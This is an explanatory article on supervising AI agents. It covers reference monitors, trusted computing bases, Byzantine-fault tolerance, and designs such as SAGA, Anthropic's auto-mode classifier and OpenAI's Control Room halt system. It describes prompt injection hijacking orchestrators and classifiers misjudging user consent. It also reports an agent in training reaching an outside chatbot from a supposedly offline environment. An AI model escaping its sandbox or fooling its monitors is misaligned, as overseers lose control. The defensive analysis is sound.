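# Trusted supervisors for AI agents: single points of failure and federations of supervisors

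## What a supervisor for AI agents is and why it must be trusted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies now let agents edit code, reconfigure servers and prepare payments, but no one can guarantee that the model will always choose well. It may misread a request or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in a document. Many designs therefore treat the agent as untrusted, meaning that the system must withstand an agent that is wrong, hijacked or hostile. These designs put a supervisor between the agent and the systems it acts on. A supervisor is a program, model or person that can approve, refuse, pause or revoke what the agent does.

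This arrangement depends on the supervisor working correctly. If a single supervisor checks every action, it is a single point of failure, because nothing else catches its mistakes. Engineers can check that supervisor more closely, or they can build a federation of several separately controlled supervisors whose combined verdicts determine what the agent may do.

### Tool calls, and an invoice to pay

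*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agent systems, describes how an agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates its state, then repeats the cycle until it reaches its goal, runs out of budget or refuses. A tool is software with a structured interface, such as a web browser, a command shell, a database, a mail account or a payment service. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, with the arguments filled in. The model only produces text, so the call has no effect until other software reads and executes it. A supervisor can be placed between the model and that software.

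A company might use an AI agent to read incoming invoices, match them with purchase orders and prepare the transfers. An invoice for €40,000 arrives in the name of a long-standing supplier. The order matches and the amount is right, but the bank details differ from those on file, and the agent proposes to pay the new account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice, and the agent's tool call would look the same in either case. Money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover, so the company's policy forbids any payment to a changed account until someone has confirmed the change with the supplier, using a contact already on file.

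A supervisor over this agent can hold four powers, though few supervisors in use hold them all. It can admit the agent by giving it an identity and deciding which tools it may access. It can approve or refuse a particular action, such as the transfer. It can pause the agent or revoke a permission, for instance after another supplier reports forged invoices. It can also record each proposed action, the verdict and the evidence for that verdict, so that an auditor can reconstruct the payment later.

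### Supervisors and orchestrators

An orchestrator is a program that splits a goal into tasks and hands them to other agents, usually called subagents. Its purpose is to get work done, but people can easily mistake it for a supervisor because it also directs the agents below it.

When an orchestrator tells a payment subagent to pay the account printed on an invoice, the subagent cannot tell whether anyone with authority asked for the payment. Anthropic ran into this problem while building an automatic approval system for its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, within the subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. The system therefore checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the task is still recognisable as the orchestrator's own choice. It checks again when the subagent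 returns its results, because the subagent may have read hostile content in the meantime.

If one program both orchestrates and supervises, the first of those checks gives little protection. The orchestrator reads invoices, web pages and other agents' output, and instructions hidden in any of these can hijack it. A single hijacking can then produce both the order to pay and the approval. Mistakes carry over too. If the program wrongly treats a new account as confirmed by the supplier, it will both plan the payment and approve it on that basis. Merging the roles also makes the system's guarantees depend on all the planning software, including the language model, when they might have depended only on a short piece of checking code.

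### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Computer security faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to reach data or a device against a table of permissions. It has to meet three requirements:

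- It mediates every access, with no route around it.
- It is tamperproof, so the programs under its control cannot alter it or its tables.
- It is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

The third requirement supports the other two, since nobody can show that a large, complex program has no gaps. In the invoice example, the first requirement fails if the agent has its own bank login, however strict the supervisor is.

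Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply the idea to agents. In their design, the model may only propose an action from a finite list, with parameters of fixed types. A deterministic function, written σ, takes the action, its parameters and the context and returns "allow" or "deny". A trusted adapter then turns an allowed proposal into a real tool call. Because σ contains no language model, text cannot persuade it. They prove that if σ is correct and covers every route to the tools, no sequence of model outputs can execute a denied action. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the theorem is mainly useful for showing where engineering effort has to go.

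The guarantee is also limited to authorisation, as Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge, and an authorised action can still do harm. Their gate could enforce "no transfer to a changed account without a confirmation on file" without exception, but it could not verify that the confirmation was genuine. A language model acting as the judge could weigh context that no rule anticipates. Bhattarai and Vu reply that a model reading the same stream of text that the attacker writes to can lower the rate of successful attacks but can never rule them out.

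The components on which such a guarantee depends make up the trusted computing base, or TCB. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. A more practical test is whether a component's failure could break the system's guarantees. "Trusted" here means that the system relies on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy, so a lone supervisor is always trusted. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in ATIS's telecommunications glossary notes that enforcement also depends on the correct input of policy parameters. For example, a payment gate that works perfectly can still let payments go to the wrong account if its supplier file contains the wrong account number.

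Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB). Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt, along with the credential store and the software that executes tools, but treats the model's output as untrusted code. Bhattarai and Vu leave the model out. The two positions suit different guarantees. Corrupted weights break a guarantee that the assistant will do what its user intends, but a guarantee that no forbidden transfer will go through can still hold if the gate works.

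### The component list of the Sovereign Assurance Boundary

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) specifies which components must be trusted and which need not be. Its design governs agents that change production infrastructure such as cloud networks. To test feasibility, He and Yu ran 2,500 admission attempts through a prototype, where "admission" means the approval of a single action. Their worked example is a firewall rule, but the invoice can go through the same steps.

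A contract compiler first turns the agent's proposal into a typed contract naming the payee, the account, the amount and the conditions that must hold before and after. An evidence collector gathers the invoice, the order and the supplier file and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the evidence changes. A consequence scorer then computes

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU,

where B is the blast radius (how much the action touches), P the extra privilege it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I its irreversibility and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. A transfer to an unfamiliar account would score high on irreversibility and uncertainty, and a high score sends the contract down a stricter path, which may include a human signature.

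If the contract meets every condition on its path, a component called the airlock signs a certificate that is valid for this contract, this evidence, one policy version, one executing identity and a limited period. The target system accepts commands only from another component, the broker, which checks the certificate again just before acting. The broker blocks the action if the certificate has expired, if the live state has drifted too far from the evidence (for example, because someone edited the supplier's record after the approval), or if the revocation epoch has advanced. The epoch is a counter, and advancing it invalidates the certificates issued under the old value.

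| Component | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Inside the TCB | Applies fixed rules and routes the remaining cases to a path |
| Assurance airlock | Inside the TCB | Checks the path's conditions, collects approvals, signs certificates |
| Private signing keys | Inside the TCB | Prove that a certificate came from the airlock |
| Revocation controller | Inside the TCB | Advances the revocation epoch and manages suspensions |
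| Sovereign execution broker | Inside the TCB | Verifies the certificate and performs the action |
| Evidence ledger | Inside the TCB | Keeps certificates and outcomes in an append-only log |
| Agent runtime | Outside | Proposes actions and holds no standing credentials |
| Contract compiler | Outside | Turns proposals into typed contracts |
| Evidence collector | Outside | Gathers evidence and computes the digest |
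| Consequence scorer | Outside | Estimates risk and sets the level of autonomy |
| Validator mesh | Outside | Signs verdicts on whether an action makes sense in context |
| Approval console | Outside | Shows contracts and evidence to human signers |
| Replay service | Outside | Reconstructs past decisions from the ledger |

The validators are outside because the airlock verifies their signatures and does not rely on how they reached their verdicts. The security argument by He and Yu holds under stated conditions, chiefly that the infrastructure accepts commands only from the broker and the airlock's key stays secret.

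The boundary between trusted and untrusted components is less clear than it looks in the table. The consequence scorer sits outside the TCB, but its score helps to choose the path. If it rated the changed bank details as routine, the contract could reach the broker without a human signature, and a bad payment could go through even though every trusted component had worked correctly. The design allows fixed rules for that class of action, which would limit the damage. He and Yu label the scorer, the compiler and the collector "security-relevant", and they concede that signed false evidence from a compromised but authorised source remains a risk. They guarantee that nothing executes without a valid certificate, but whether the certificate should have been issued also depends on components outside the TCB.

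### How a supervisor can fail

Distributed computing, the study of programs that cooperate across several machines, classifies failures by what other components can observe. In a crash fault, a component stops. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including lie or equivocate (send different parties conflicting statements about the same matter). A supervisor with a Byzantine fault could tell the payment system that it approved the transfer and tell the auditor that it refused.

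A supervisor can fail because it is compromised or because it is fooled, and the cause matters as much as the failure itself. A compromised supervisor no longer runs its intended code or follows its protocol. For example, an intruder may control its signing key and issue approvals without any check. A fooled supervisor runs exactly the code its builders intended but still gives a wrong verdict, for example because the supplier file contains a false confirmation that the supervisor reads correctly. Inspecting the software could reveal the first problem but not the second.

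Such failures can violate two properties, safety and liveness. Safety, in the technical sense, means that the system never carries out a forbidden action. Liveness means that it eventually carries out every permitted one. A payment system that never pays anyone is safe but has no liveness, so a design has to be judged on both. When a supervisor crashes, the system's default determines which property is lost. A system that fails closed refuses every action while the supervisor is down, so honest suppliers wait for their money. One that fails open keeps paying without checks, so it loses safety. A Byzantine supervisor can violate both properties by approving a fraudulent invoice while blocking genuine ones. A fooled supervisor can violate either property each time it gives a wrong verdict.

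### Two supervisors in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of the requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In "auto mode", a separate classifier model handles these approvals. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool output because hostile instructions usually enter there. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a second stage that reasons before deciding. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human.

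The second stage cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% across 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, the classifier's code was working as intended when it mistook a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) for permission to overwrite the project's history.

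Human approvers can miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests, which suggests fatigue. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

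Auto mode does not meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. File reads and edits inside the project do not go through the classifier, and no one can verify a large language model the way one verifies a small program. Anthropic instead offers a measured error rate. OpenAI made a similar choice for its coding agent, Codex, which runs in a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can touch. A separate agent reviews Codex's requests to cross the sandbox's boundary and approves around 99% of them. OpenAI describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the reviewer replaces the human and the sandbox's rules stay the same.

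OpenAI's central halt system uses the power to pause and revoke. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's protections as layers, including model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops a model when monitoring raises an alarm. The system connects every research job that draws output from a model, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains the mechanism. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache that holds recent permissions.

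Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from the jobs under its control until service returns. OpenAI thus gives up some liveness for safety, accepting that an outage in one central system can stop its frontier research. Refusing by default handles a supervisor that has stopped responding, or tampering that the engine can detect. It would not help if Control Room kept answering but wrongly listed a job as permitted.

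The 35 seconds also start only when a person or program gives the order to stop. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, and a person had been investigating for nearly all of that time.

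## The assumption that the supervisor is not Byzantine

The guarantees of most designs for supervising AI agents hold only while the supervisor follows its protocol. Some designs tolerate a supervisor that crashes, but few tolerate one that sends false information. Assuming that the supervisor is not Byzantine is convenient, and researchers in one branch of distributed computing have proved how much this assumption can help.

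### One reliable supervisor and many dishonest workers

*Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann, 2025) studies large calculations that run on strangers' computers. SETI@home, for example, used volunteers' computers to search astronomical data for signs of extraterrestrial life. Its server gave each task to two volunteers, and to more if their answers disagreed. This kind of voting catches isolated cheats, but a large group that agrees on a false answer can win the vote.

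The model has four roles. A source stores the input, a target collects the solution, and workers carry out the tasks in between. A supervisor assigns the tasks and tells each worker which other workers to get its inputs from. The supervisor knows which tasks depend on which, but it doesn't have to handle the full data. Whenever it needs a worker, it picks one at random, and that worker is adversarial with probability at most β. A single adversary controls all the adversarial workers and knows everything that has happened so far, but it cannot predict future picks. The source, the target and the supervisor always work on time, never crash and never send false information.

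In the simplest case, the tasks form a chain of length n. The supervisor assigns a worker to the first task, waits for it to report success, and moves on to the next. A worker that receives a bad input rejects it. The supervisor cannot tell whether the rejecting worker or the previous one is lying, so it replaces both and goes back one step. The adversary does the most damage by always rejecting. Each round then moves the calculation forward one step with probability 1 − β and back one step with probability β, for an average gain of 1 − 2β steps.

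The 2025 paper proved that this works for β up to 1/12. A follow-up with the same main title, *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026), extended the proof to every β below 1/2. In that range, the chain takes about n/(1 − 2β) rounds, which is five rounds per task at β = 0.4. Above 1/2, the calculation tends to move backwards, and the time to finish grows exponentially with n.

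The follow-up also gives a different algorithm that copes with a dishonest majority:

1. The supervisor assigns γ workers to each task, one per round.
2. Each new worker asks those who recently held the same task for their output and checks what they send. If one output passes, the worker adopts it and computes nothing.
3. If none passes, the worker asks the recent workers on each preceding task for its inputs, or asks the source if there is no preceding task. It checks the inputs and runs the task if it has a correct one from each.
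4. The worker stays available for a fixed number of rounds, called 2δ, to pass on its result.

The theorem covers any constant β below 1. Take n tasks, let D be the length of the longest chain of dependent tasks, and let d bound the number of tasks that feed into or depend on any one task. If γ = Θ(log n) and δ = Θ(log₁/β(d) · log₁/β(log n)), the target receives the correct solution with high probability within

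O(D · log₁/β(d) · log₁/β(log n) + log n)

rounds. (Θ and O leave out constant factors, and "with high probability" means that the chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as a power of 1/n.) Honest workers run each task only 1 + o(1) times on average, so almost none of their effort goes to waste.

A dishonest majority cannot get a false output accepted, because each output is checked rather than put to a vote. One honest worker per task is therefore enough. If a fraction β of workers is adversarial, the chance that all γ workers on a task are adversarial is β^γ. To keep the chance of this happening on any of 1,000 tasks below one in a thousand, the supervisor needs 20 workers per task at β = 0.5, 132 at β = 0.9 and 1,375 at β = 0.99. This calculation is simpler than the real proof, which must also show that honest workers arrive close enough together in time to hand over their results.

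The approach depends on a check that takes much less computation than the task itself. The 2025 paper gives one check for sorting and another for matrix multiplication. The tool for matrix multiplication is Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a worker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with m rows and columns, this takes about m² steps, compared with m³ for standard multiplication. A wrong C passes each test with probability at most 1/2, so its chance of passing twenty independent tests is less than one in a million.

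Much of the work that companies give to AI agents has no such check. Software can easily confirm that an invoice matches its purchase order, but it can't determine from those two documents whether the supplier really changed banks. The theorem applies to agents only where there is an easy and reliable way to test the result.

It also does not cover a supervisor that lies. The calculation is guaranteed to finish only if the supervisor draws workers at random. In the matrix and sorting solutions, the supervisor also holds digests that help workers check their inputs, so correctness depends on the supervisor's honesty too. Augustine and colleagues suggest that a quorum of the participants could replace the supervisor, but only if few enough of them are adversarial. A pool of volunteers that is 90% dishonest can therefore do the calculation under an honest supervisor, but a quorum of those volunteers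 cannot replace that supervisor.

### What recent agent designs trust

Designs for AI agents make similar assumptions, though they differ in which components they trust. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines SAGA, a system in which a central "Provider" registers users and agents and decides which agents may contact each other. SAGA's threat model allows agents to deviate from the protocol in any way, but it assumes that the Provider, the supervisor here, runs every protocol faithfully and keeps its records confidential, intact and available.

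*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses the risk that an agent's information goes out of date while it reasons, a different problem from the one their Sovereign Assurance Boundary addresses. A purchasing agent might read the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, then think for several seconds before it submits an order. Any of the four may have changed by then. In their design, trusted mediators record everything the agent sees. A gate then protects those facts against change, rechecks them, and keeps them protected until the database has stored the order. A strict mode refuses the order if any recorded fact has changed, while a looser mode accepts changes as long as the order still satisfies current policy.

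The trusted parts include the mediators, the registries of operations and policies, the gate, the database engine and the rules by which outside issuers vouch for certificates and approvals. The proofs assume that these components are "correct and fail-stop", meaning they either work properly or stop. He and Yu explicitly place Byzantine mediators, registries, gates, databases and issuers outside the model.

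One of He and Yu's test cases shows why it matters whether the gate is "correct". While an agent reasons about an order for 60 units, the amount already committed rises from 20 to 45 and the cap falls from 100 to 80. He and Yu first say that the gate must refuse the order, since 60 + 45 is 105, which is over the cap. In their results, however, they report that the looser mode admitted the order in every run, and count this as a success on the ground that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. Either the write-up contains a mistake or the prototype approved an order over the limit. If the gate was wrong, no other component in the design would have caught the error.

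Other researchers allow some of the approvers to be dishonest. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, consider payments that need signatures from a qualified set of signers. They define the "authority cut" of an action x as

κ(x) = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬ₓ,

where 𝒬ₓ is the collection of signer sets that may authorise x. The authority cut is the smallest number of compromised signers who can produce a valid approval for a false claim. It is one when a single signature suffices and two under a two-of-three rule. The bound requires that the signers control their credentials independently and that honest signers do not endorse unsupported claims.

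The bound assumes that the adversary cannot compromise the tool-side verifier, which checks the signatures before the payment goes through. A two-of-three rule doubles the number of signers an attacker needs, but one compromised verifier could still let a false payment through. The change is still worthwhile because the verifier is a short deterministic check, and engineers can inspect it far more thoroughly than they can inspect three signers.

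A network of supervisors may still need a trusted one. *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhu and Chen from those cited earlier) models competing teams of agents that cannot see what their rivals do. Each supervisor collects reports from some of the teams, exchanges estimates with other supervisors and passes the results back to the agents. These supervisors provide information and do not approve actions, but the question of whom to trust is the same.

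Their attack model allows only teams to be Byzantine, meaning that they report an action other than the one they took in at least one round. Supervisors can have inaccurate estimates, but the model does not include supervisors that deliberately send false ones. It requires only one supervisor for each team, so a team's reports may reach the network through a single supervisor. Several supervisors share the work, and the system relies on all of them to be honest.

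| Design | What it trusts | Faults it covers | Faults it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustine and colleagues: supervised computing | Supervisor, source and target | Byzantine workers, up to any constant fraction below 1 | Any fault in the three trusted roles, including a crash |
| SAGA, as Laws and colleagues describe it | The Provider | Byzantine agents, and crashes if the Provider runs on several machines | A Byzantine Provider |
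| He and Yu: transactions | Mediators, registries, gate, database and issuers | An untrusted agent, lost or repeated messages, and trusted parts that stop | Byzantine faults in any trusted part |
| Zhu and colleagues: signed approvals | Tool-side verifier and the authoritative records | Compromised signers, if they do not form a qualified set | A compromised verifier, or signers who share credentials |
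| Zhu and colleagues: supervisor network | All supervisors | Byzantine teams and errors in supervisors' estimates | Supervisors that lie |

### Why Raft copies do not stop a lying leader

Engineers usually protect an important service by running it on several machines. The SAGA design proposes doing this for its Provider with the Raft algorithm, although Laws and colleagues note that SAGA doesn't include an implementation. Raft keeps identical logs on a group of machines. One machine, the leader, receives each request, adds it to its log and sends it to the others. Once a majority of the machines have stored the entry, the leader treats it as final. If the leader stops responding, the remaining machines elect a new one by majority, and each votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own.

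With 2f + 1 machines, a majority is f + 1, so the group can continue after f crashes. Any two majorities have 2f + 2 members in total, one more than the number of machines, so they share at least one machine. At least one voter in every election therefore holds the latest final entry, and the new leader will hold it too.

This argument assumes that every machine reports its log truthfully. Suppose three machines jointly supervise the payment agent and an intruder controls the leader. If the leader records a false approval for the €40,000 transfer, the two honest machines will store it, because Raft only requires them to keep the same log, not to repeat the supervisor's check. All three logs will then contain the false approval. The leader can also equivocate by sending the payment system a verdict that never entered the log. The overlap between majorities does not help if the only machine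 they share is the compromised one.

Laws and colleagues therefore give their attacker control of up to f of the 2f + 1 machines that run the Provider's access rules, including the leader, and a corresponding minority of the database machines. Raft would survive the crash of that many machines without losing data. Tolerating false messages from them requires a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which in its standard form needs 3f + 1 machines and more rounds of messages.

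Copying the supervisor onto more machines can even increase the risk of compromise. Suppose that each machine independently has a 1% chance of being down and a 1% chance of being under an intruder's control. A single machine leaves the company without a supervisor 1% of the time, while a group of three fails only when at least two are down, or about 0.03% of the time. But the chance that an intruder controls at least one machine rises from 1% to about 3%, and any of the three may become leader. Laws and colleagues likewise point out that spreading SAGA's Provider over a network of machines gives attackers more targets.

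### The case for a single trusted supervisor

Researchers make this assumption partly because it keeps proofs manageable. If the gate always follows its protocol, a proof has to cover only what the agents and the network might do. He and Yu's proof that their strict mode is equivalent to handling orders one at a time relies on the gate taking all its locks before it checks anything and releasing none until the order is stored. The proof would fail at the first step if the gate or an issuer could lie about holding a lock. A longer proof could in principle cover dishonest components, but the system would have to be more complicated, and complicated systems have more bugs.

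Speed also matters. He and Yu measured an average overhead of 3.22 milliseconds per order, compared with the 1.4 seconds their simulated agents spent reasoning. When Laws and colleagues rebuilt SAGA's Provider to withstand machines that send false messages, its throughput for the most common requests fell to roughly 1% of the original. A company whose agents make a few large payments a day could accept that slowdown, but one whose agents contact each other thousands of times a second probably could not.

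A single supervisor also lets one team set the policy, one log record the verdicts, and one command stop every agent, as with OpenAI's Control Room. When three organisations each approve part of an action, it may take longer to find out who was responsible for a bad action and to stop the next one.

Even with several supervisors, some component has to collect their verdicts and let the action through, and the system must trust that component. Designers can make the trusted part smaller and simpler, but they can't remove it. Augustine and colleagues come close to a minimal trusted part with a supervisor that only assigns tasks and makes introductions. The 2026 paper suggests that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, might serve as the trusted part, though it leaves the details open.

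### The case against it

A supervisor's control over every agent is enough to make it worth attacking. SAGA's Provider holds users' email addresses and login details as well as the rules on which agents may talk to each other, so an intruder would gain both private data and control over access. Laws and colleagues point out that companies would probably run the Provider in a public or private cloud, where it would be exposed to dishonest insiders and to attacks from other programs on the same hardware. These risks don't prove that a compromise is likely, and Laws and colleagues carried out their attacks on a test system. But a design that assumes the supervisor is not Byzantine leaves its users without an estimate of how much they would lose if it were compromised.

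Some governance tools run in the same process as the agents they govern. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises this design. The paper's main example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which, it notes, describes itself as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". An agent that gains control of the shared process may also gain control of the supervisor, making it Byzantine. The design must therefore assume that an untrusted agent will never gain control of the process.

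Zou and colleagues propose a separate security layer, or kernel, that every input, memory and action has to pass through. The design's two trust anchors are the local kernel and a remote registry that issues credentials. The kernel meets Anderson's requirement of complete mediation better than an optional plug-in does, but it also puts more power in one place, because a Byzantine kernel would control what the agent reads and remembers as well as what it does.

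### Language models inside the trusted computing base

A supervisor that depends on a language model can give false verdicts even without an intruder. Designers have a good reason to use one, because some checks require understanding text. As Zou and colleagues explain, an ordinary operating system controls which files and network connections a program may use, but an instruction hidden in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks none of the system's rules. Recognising that instruction is one such check, and deciding whether a payment is what the user wanted is another. Fixed rules can settle some of these questions. For the rest, the practical choice is usually between a person and a language model.

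If the model's approval is enough to let an action through, the model is part of the trusted computing base, but it fits the assumptions in the table poorly. A fail-stop component stops when it can't do its job, whereas a fooled model returns an ordinary approval, as Anthropic's classifier did when it misjudged what a user had agreed to. The rest of the system can't distinguish this from a false approval by a compromised model. A model may also give different verdicts on the same action when two parties describe it differently, which looks like equivocation even though nobody intended to deceive. A proof that excludes Byzantine supervisors therefore doesn't cover many of the ways a model-based supervisor may fail.

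One response, used in Bhattarai and Vu's design, is to let models propose actions but leave the final decision to fixed code. Zhu and colleagues tested this with their signed approvals. When the approval was invalid, Nvidia's Nemotron model still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Meta's Llama in 54.2%. The verifier blocked all of these requests, which was certain in advance because it is designed to reject every invalid approval. But the high rate of requests shows that the models would have offered little protection on their own.

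A separate test with Llama confirmed that the same verifier can accept a false claim if compromised signers have properly endorsed it. A language model acting as a signer could cause the same failure just by accepting a forged document as genuine. A company that needs only a guarantee about signatures can therefore keep its models out of the trusted computing base, but a guarantee against fraud also depends on whoever or whatever judges the evidence.

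## What is lost when the only supervisor fails

SAGA, the agent registry described in the previous section, shows these losses in detail. Its four designers published the full protocol, and two of them later worked out what a malicious supervisor could do to it.

### How SAGA handles one request

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let people decide which other agents may contact their own. Its supervisor, called the Provider, enforces a contact policy that the user writes for each agent. Users register first, and an outside identity service confirms that each one is human. A user then registers an agent by uploading its network address, public keys, contact policy and the public halves of a batch of one-time keys. The supervisor stores these public halves, and the agent keeps the secret halves.

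A contact policy is a list of patterns, each with a budget of one-time keys. In one example, any agent at a certain company gets 25 keys, any calendar agent there gets 10, and Alice's calendar agent gets 15. Alice's calendar agent matches all three patterns, but only the most specific one applies. An agent that matches no pattern gets no keys.

Suppose the payment agent wants to ask the supplier's billing agent whether the bank details on the €40,000 invoice really changed:

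1. The payment agent opens an encrypted connection to the supervisor and names the agent it wants to reach.
2. The supervisor checks the billing agent's contact policy. If a rule matches and some budget remains, it sends back the billing agent's address, its certificates and a single one-time key, and lowers the budget by one.
3. The payment agent checks the supplier's signatures on this information and connects to the billing agent directly. It presents the one-time key, along with a signature from the supervisor that proves its own registration.
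4. The two agents compute a shared secret. If the one-time key has secret half s and public half gˢ, and the payment agent has secret key b and public key gᵇ, then each agent can combine its own secret with the other's public value to get gᵇˢ. The supervisor has only the public values, so it can't compute this number.
5. The billing agent uses the shared secret to encrypt an access token, which specifies its holder, an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The payment agent attaches the token to each message until the token runs out, then returns to step 1.

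The supervisor issues tokens but does not relay the agents' requests. If each token allows Q requests, an agent that makes m requests must contact the supervisor ⌈m/Q⌉ times, so 100 requests at Q = 10 require ten contacts. A larger Q saves time but lets a hijacked agent act for longer before the supervisor checks it again.

Syros and colleagues tested the prototype against eight kinds of hostile agent. The protocol stopped seven, and the eighth, which held a valid token, could act only until the token expired. The supervisor stopped two of the seven by rejecting an agent that the contact policy excluded and another that tried to register without a human. Those two protections depend on the supervisor following the rules. The threat model assumes that it always does so and is at worst "honest-but-curious", meaning that it may study who contacts whom.

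### Six kinds of harm from a malicious supervisor

Laws and colleagues drop that assumption and sort the resulting harms into six categories.

| Harm | Guarantee lost | Spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid users can't join | Availability | The targeted users | Possibly none, even after a clean restart |
| Nobody can trace an agent to a person | Integrity, and sometimes confidentiality | Every agent that the untraceable one can contact | Difficult, because all users may have to prove their identity again |
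| Private data leaks | Confidentiality | Beyond SAGA, for example to other accounts with the same password | None |
| Users can't update or revoke their agents | Availability and integrity | The targeted users | A restart returns control, but can't undo contact made in the meantime |
| Agents make forbidden contact | Integrity and confidentiality | The targeted agents | A restart restores the rules, but the damage may be permanent |
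| Agents can't make permitted contact | Availability | The targeted agents | A restart restores contact, but failed work may stay failed |

The first and last rows are losses of liveness, and forbidden contact is a loss of safety. Losing control of an agent can be either, since a user might be unable to renew a useful agent's keys (liveness) or to shut down a rogue one (safety). A leak of private data is neither, because it can happen without any agent acting.

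In the invoice example, a malicious supervisor could keep the payment agent from reaching the supplier, delaying a legitimate payment. It could also let a fraudster's agent contact the payment agent against the company's policy. If the supervisor had registered the fraudster without checking their identity, the company would not know whom to pursue. Laws and colleagues consider this combination of forbidden contact and lost traceability especially harmful.

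Engineers can restart a compromised supervisor from a clean copy, but this doesn't repair all the damage. SAGA allows one identity per person, so a corrupted record may keep someone locked out after the restart. An administrator could presumably fix one such record by hand once somebody noticed it, but checking every user's identity again is a much bigger job. No repair can make a leaked email address private again.

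The damage also depends on which part of the supervisor an intruder controls. An intruder who controls the part that applies the access rules can cause only the last two harms in the table. One who controls the database can cause all of them except the loss of traceability, and one who controls the part that runs the protocols can cause all six. Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks, at least one from each category. Eight mainly violated integrity, six availability and two confidentiality, but these numbers reflect what the team chose to test, not which failures are most likely. Replication and auditing can protect against several of the harms, but neither stops a supervisor from leaking data it legitimately holds.

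Some of SAGA's protections should hold even if the supervisor is malicious, because users sign their agents' keys and addresses, and the agents talk over encrypted connections that bypass the supervisor. These protections depend on an independent authority to issue the certificates that identify each agent. In the prototype, however, the certificate authority runs as part of the supervisor, so one compromise could undermine both.

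### Errors at the centre of an agent system

A central component can also do a lot of damage without an intruder. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) considered organisations that control all of their own agents, and judged that most of the risk at the time came from unreliable models rather than deceptive ones. One of their main concerns was that an agent's mistake can pass to other agents, which build on it.

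The best evidence on central components concerns orchestrators rather than supervisors. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a separate paper from the two cited earlier under those surnames) tested more than twenty models as orchestrator of the same seven agents on 679 tasks. Completion rates ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better. But the other agents stayed the same, so the gap must come mostly from the orchestrator.

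Zhu and colleagues also examined failed tasks in four systems where GPT-4o was the orchestrator. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for an average of 67.7% of the failures and the other agents for the rest. This is weaker evidence that the orchestrator is the bottleneck, because orchestrators often try to work around other agents' mistakes, and a failure that started elsewhere can then look like bad planning.

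Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. When the researchers turned down GPT-5's reasoning effort, it used about 69% fewer tokens (units of text a model processes), and the share of steps it got right rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. They think the model's own reasoning crowded out the reports from the other agents.

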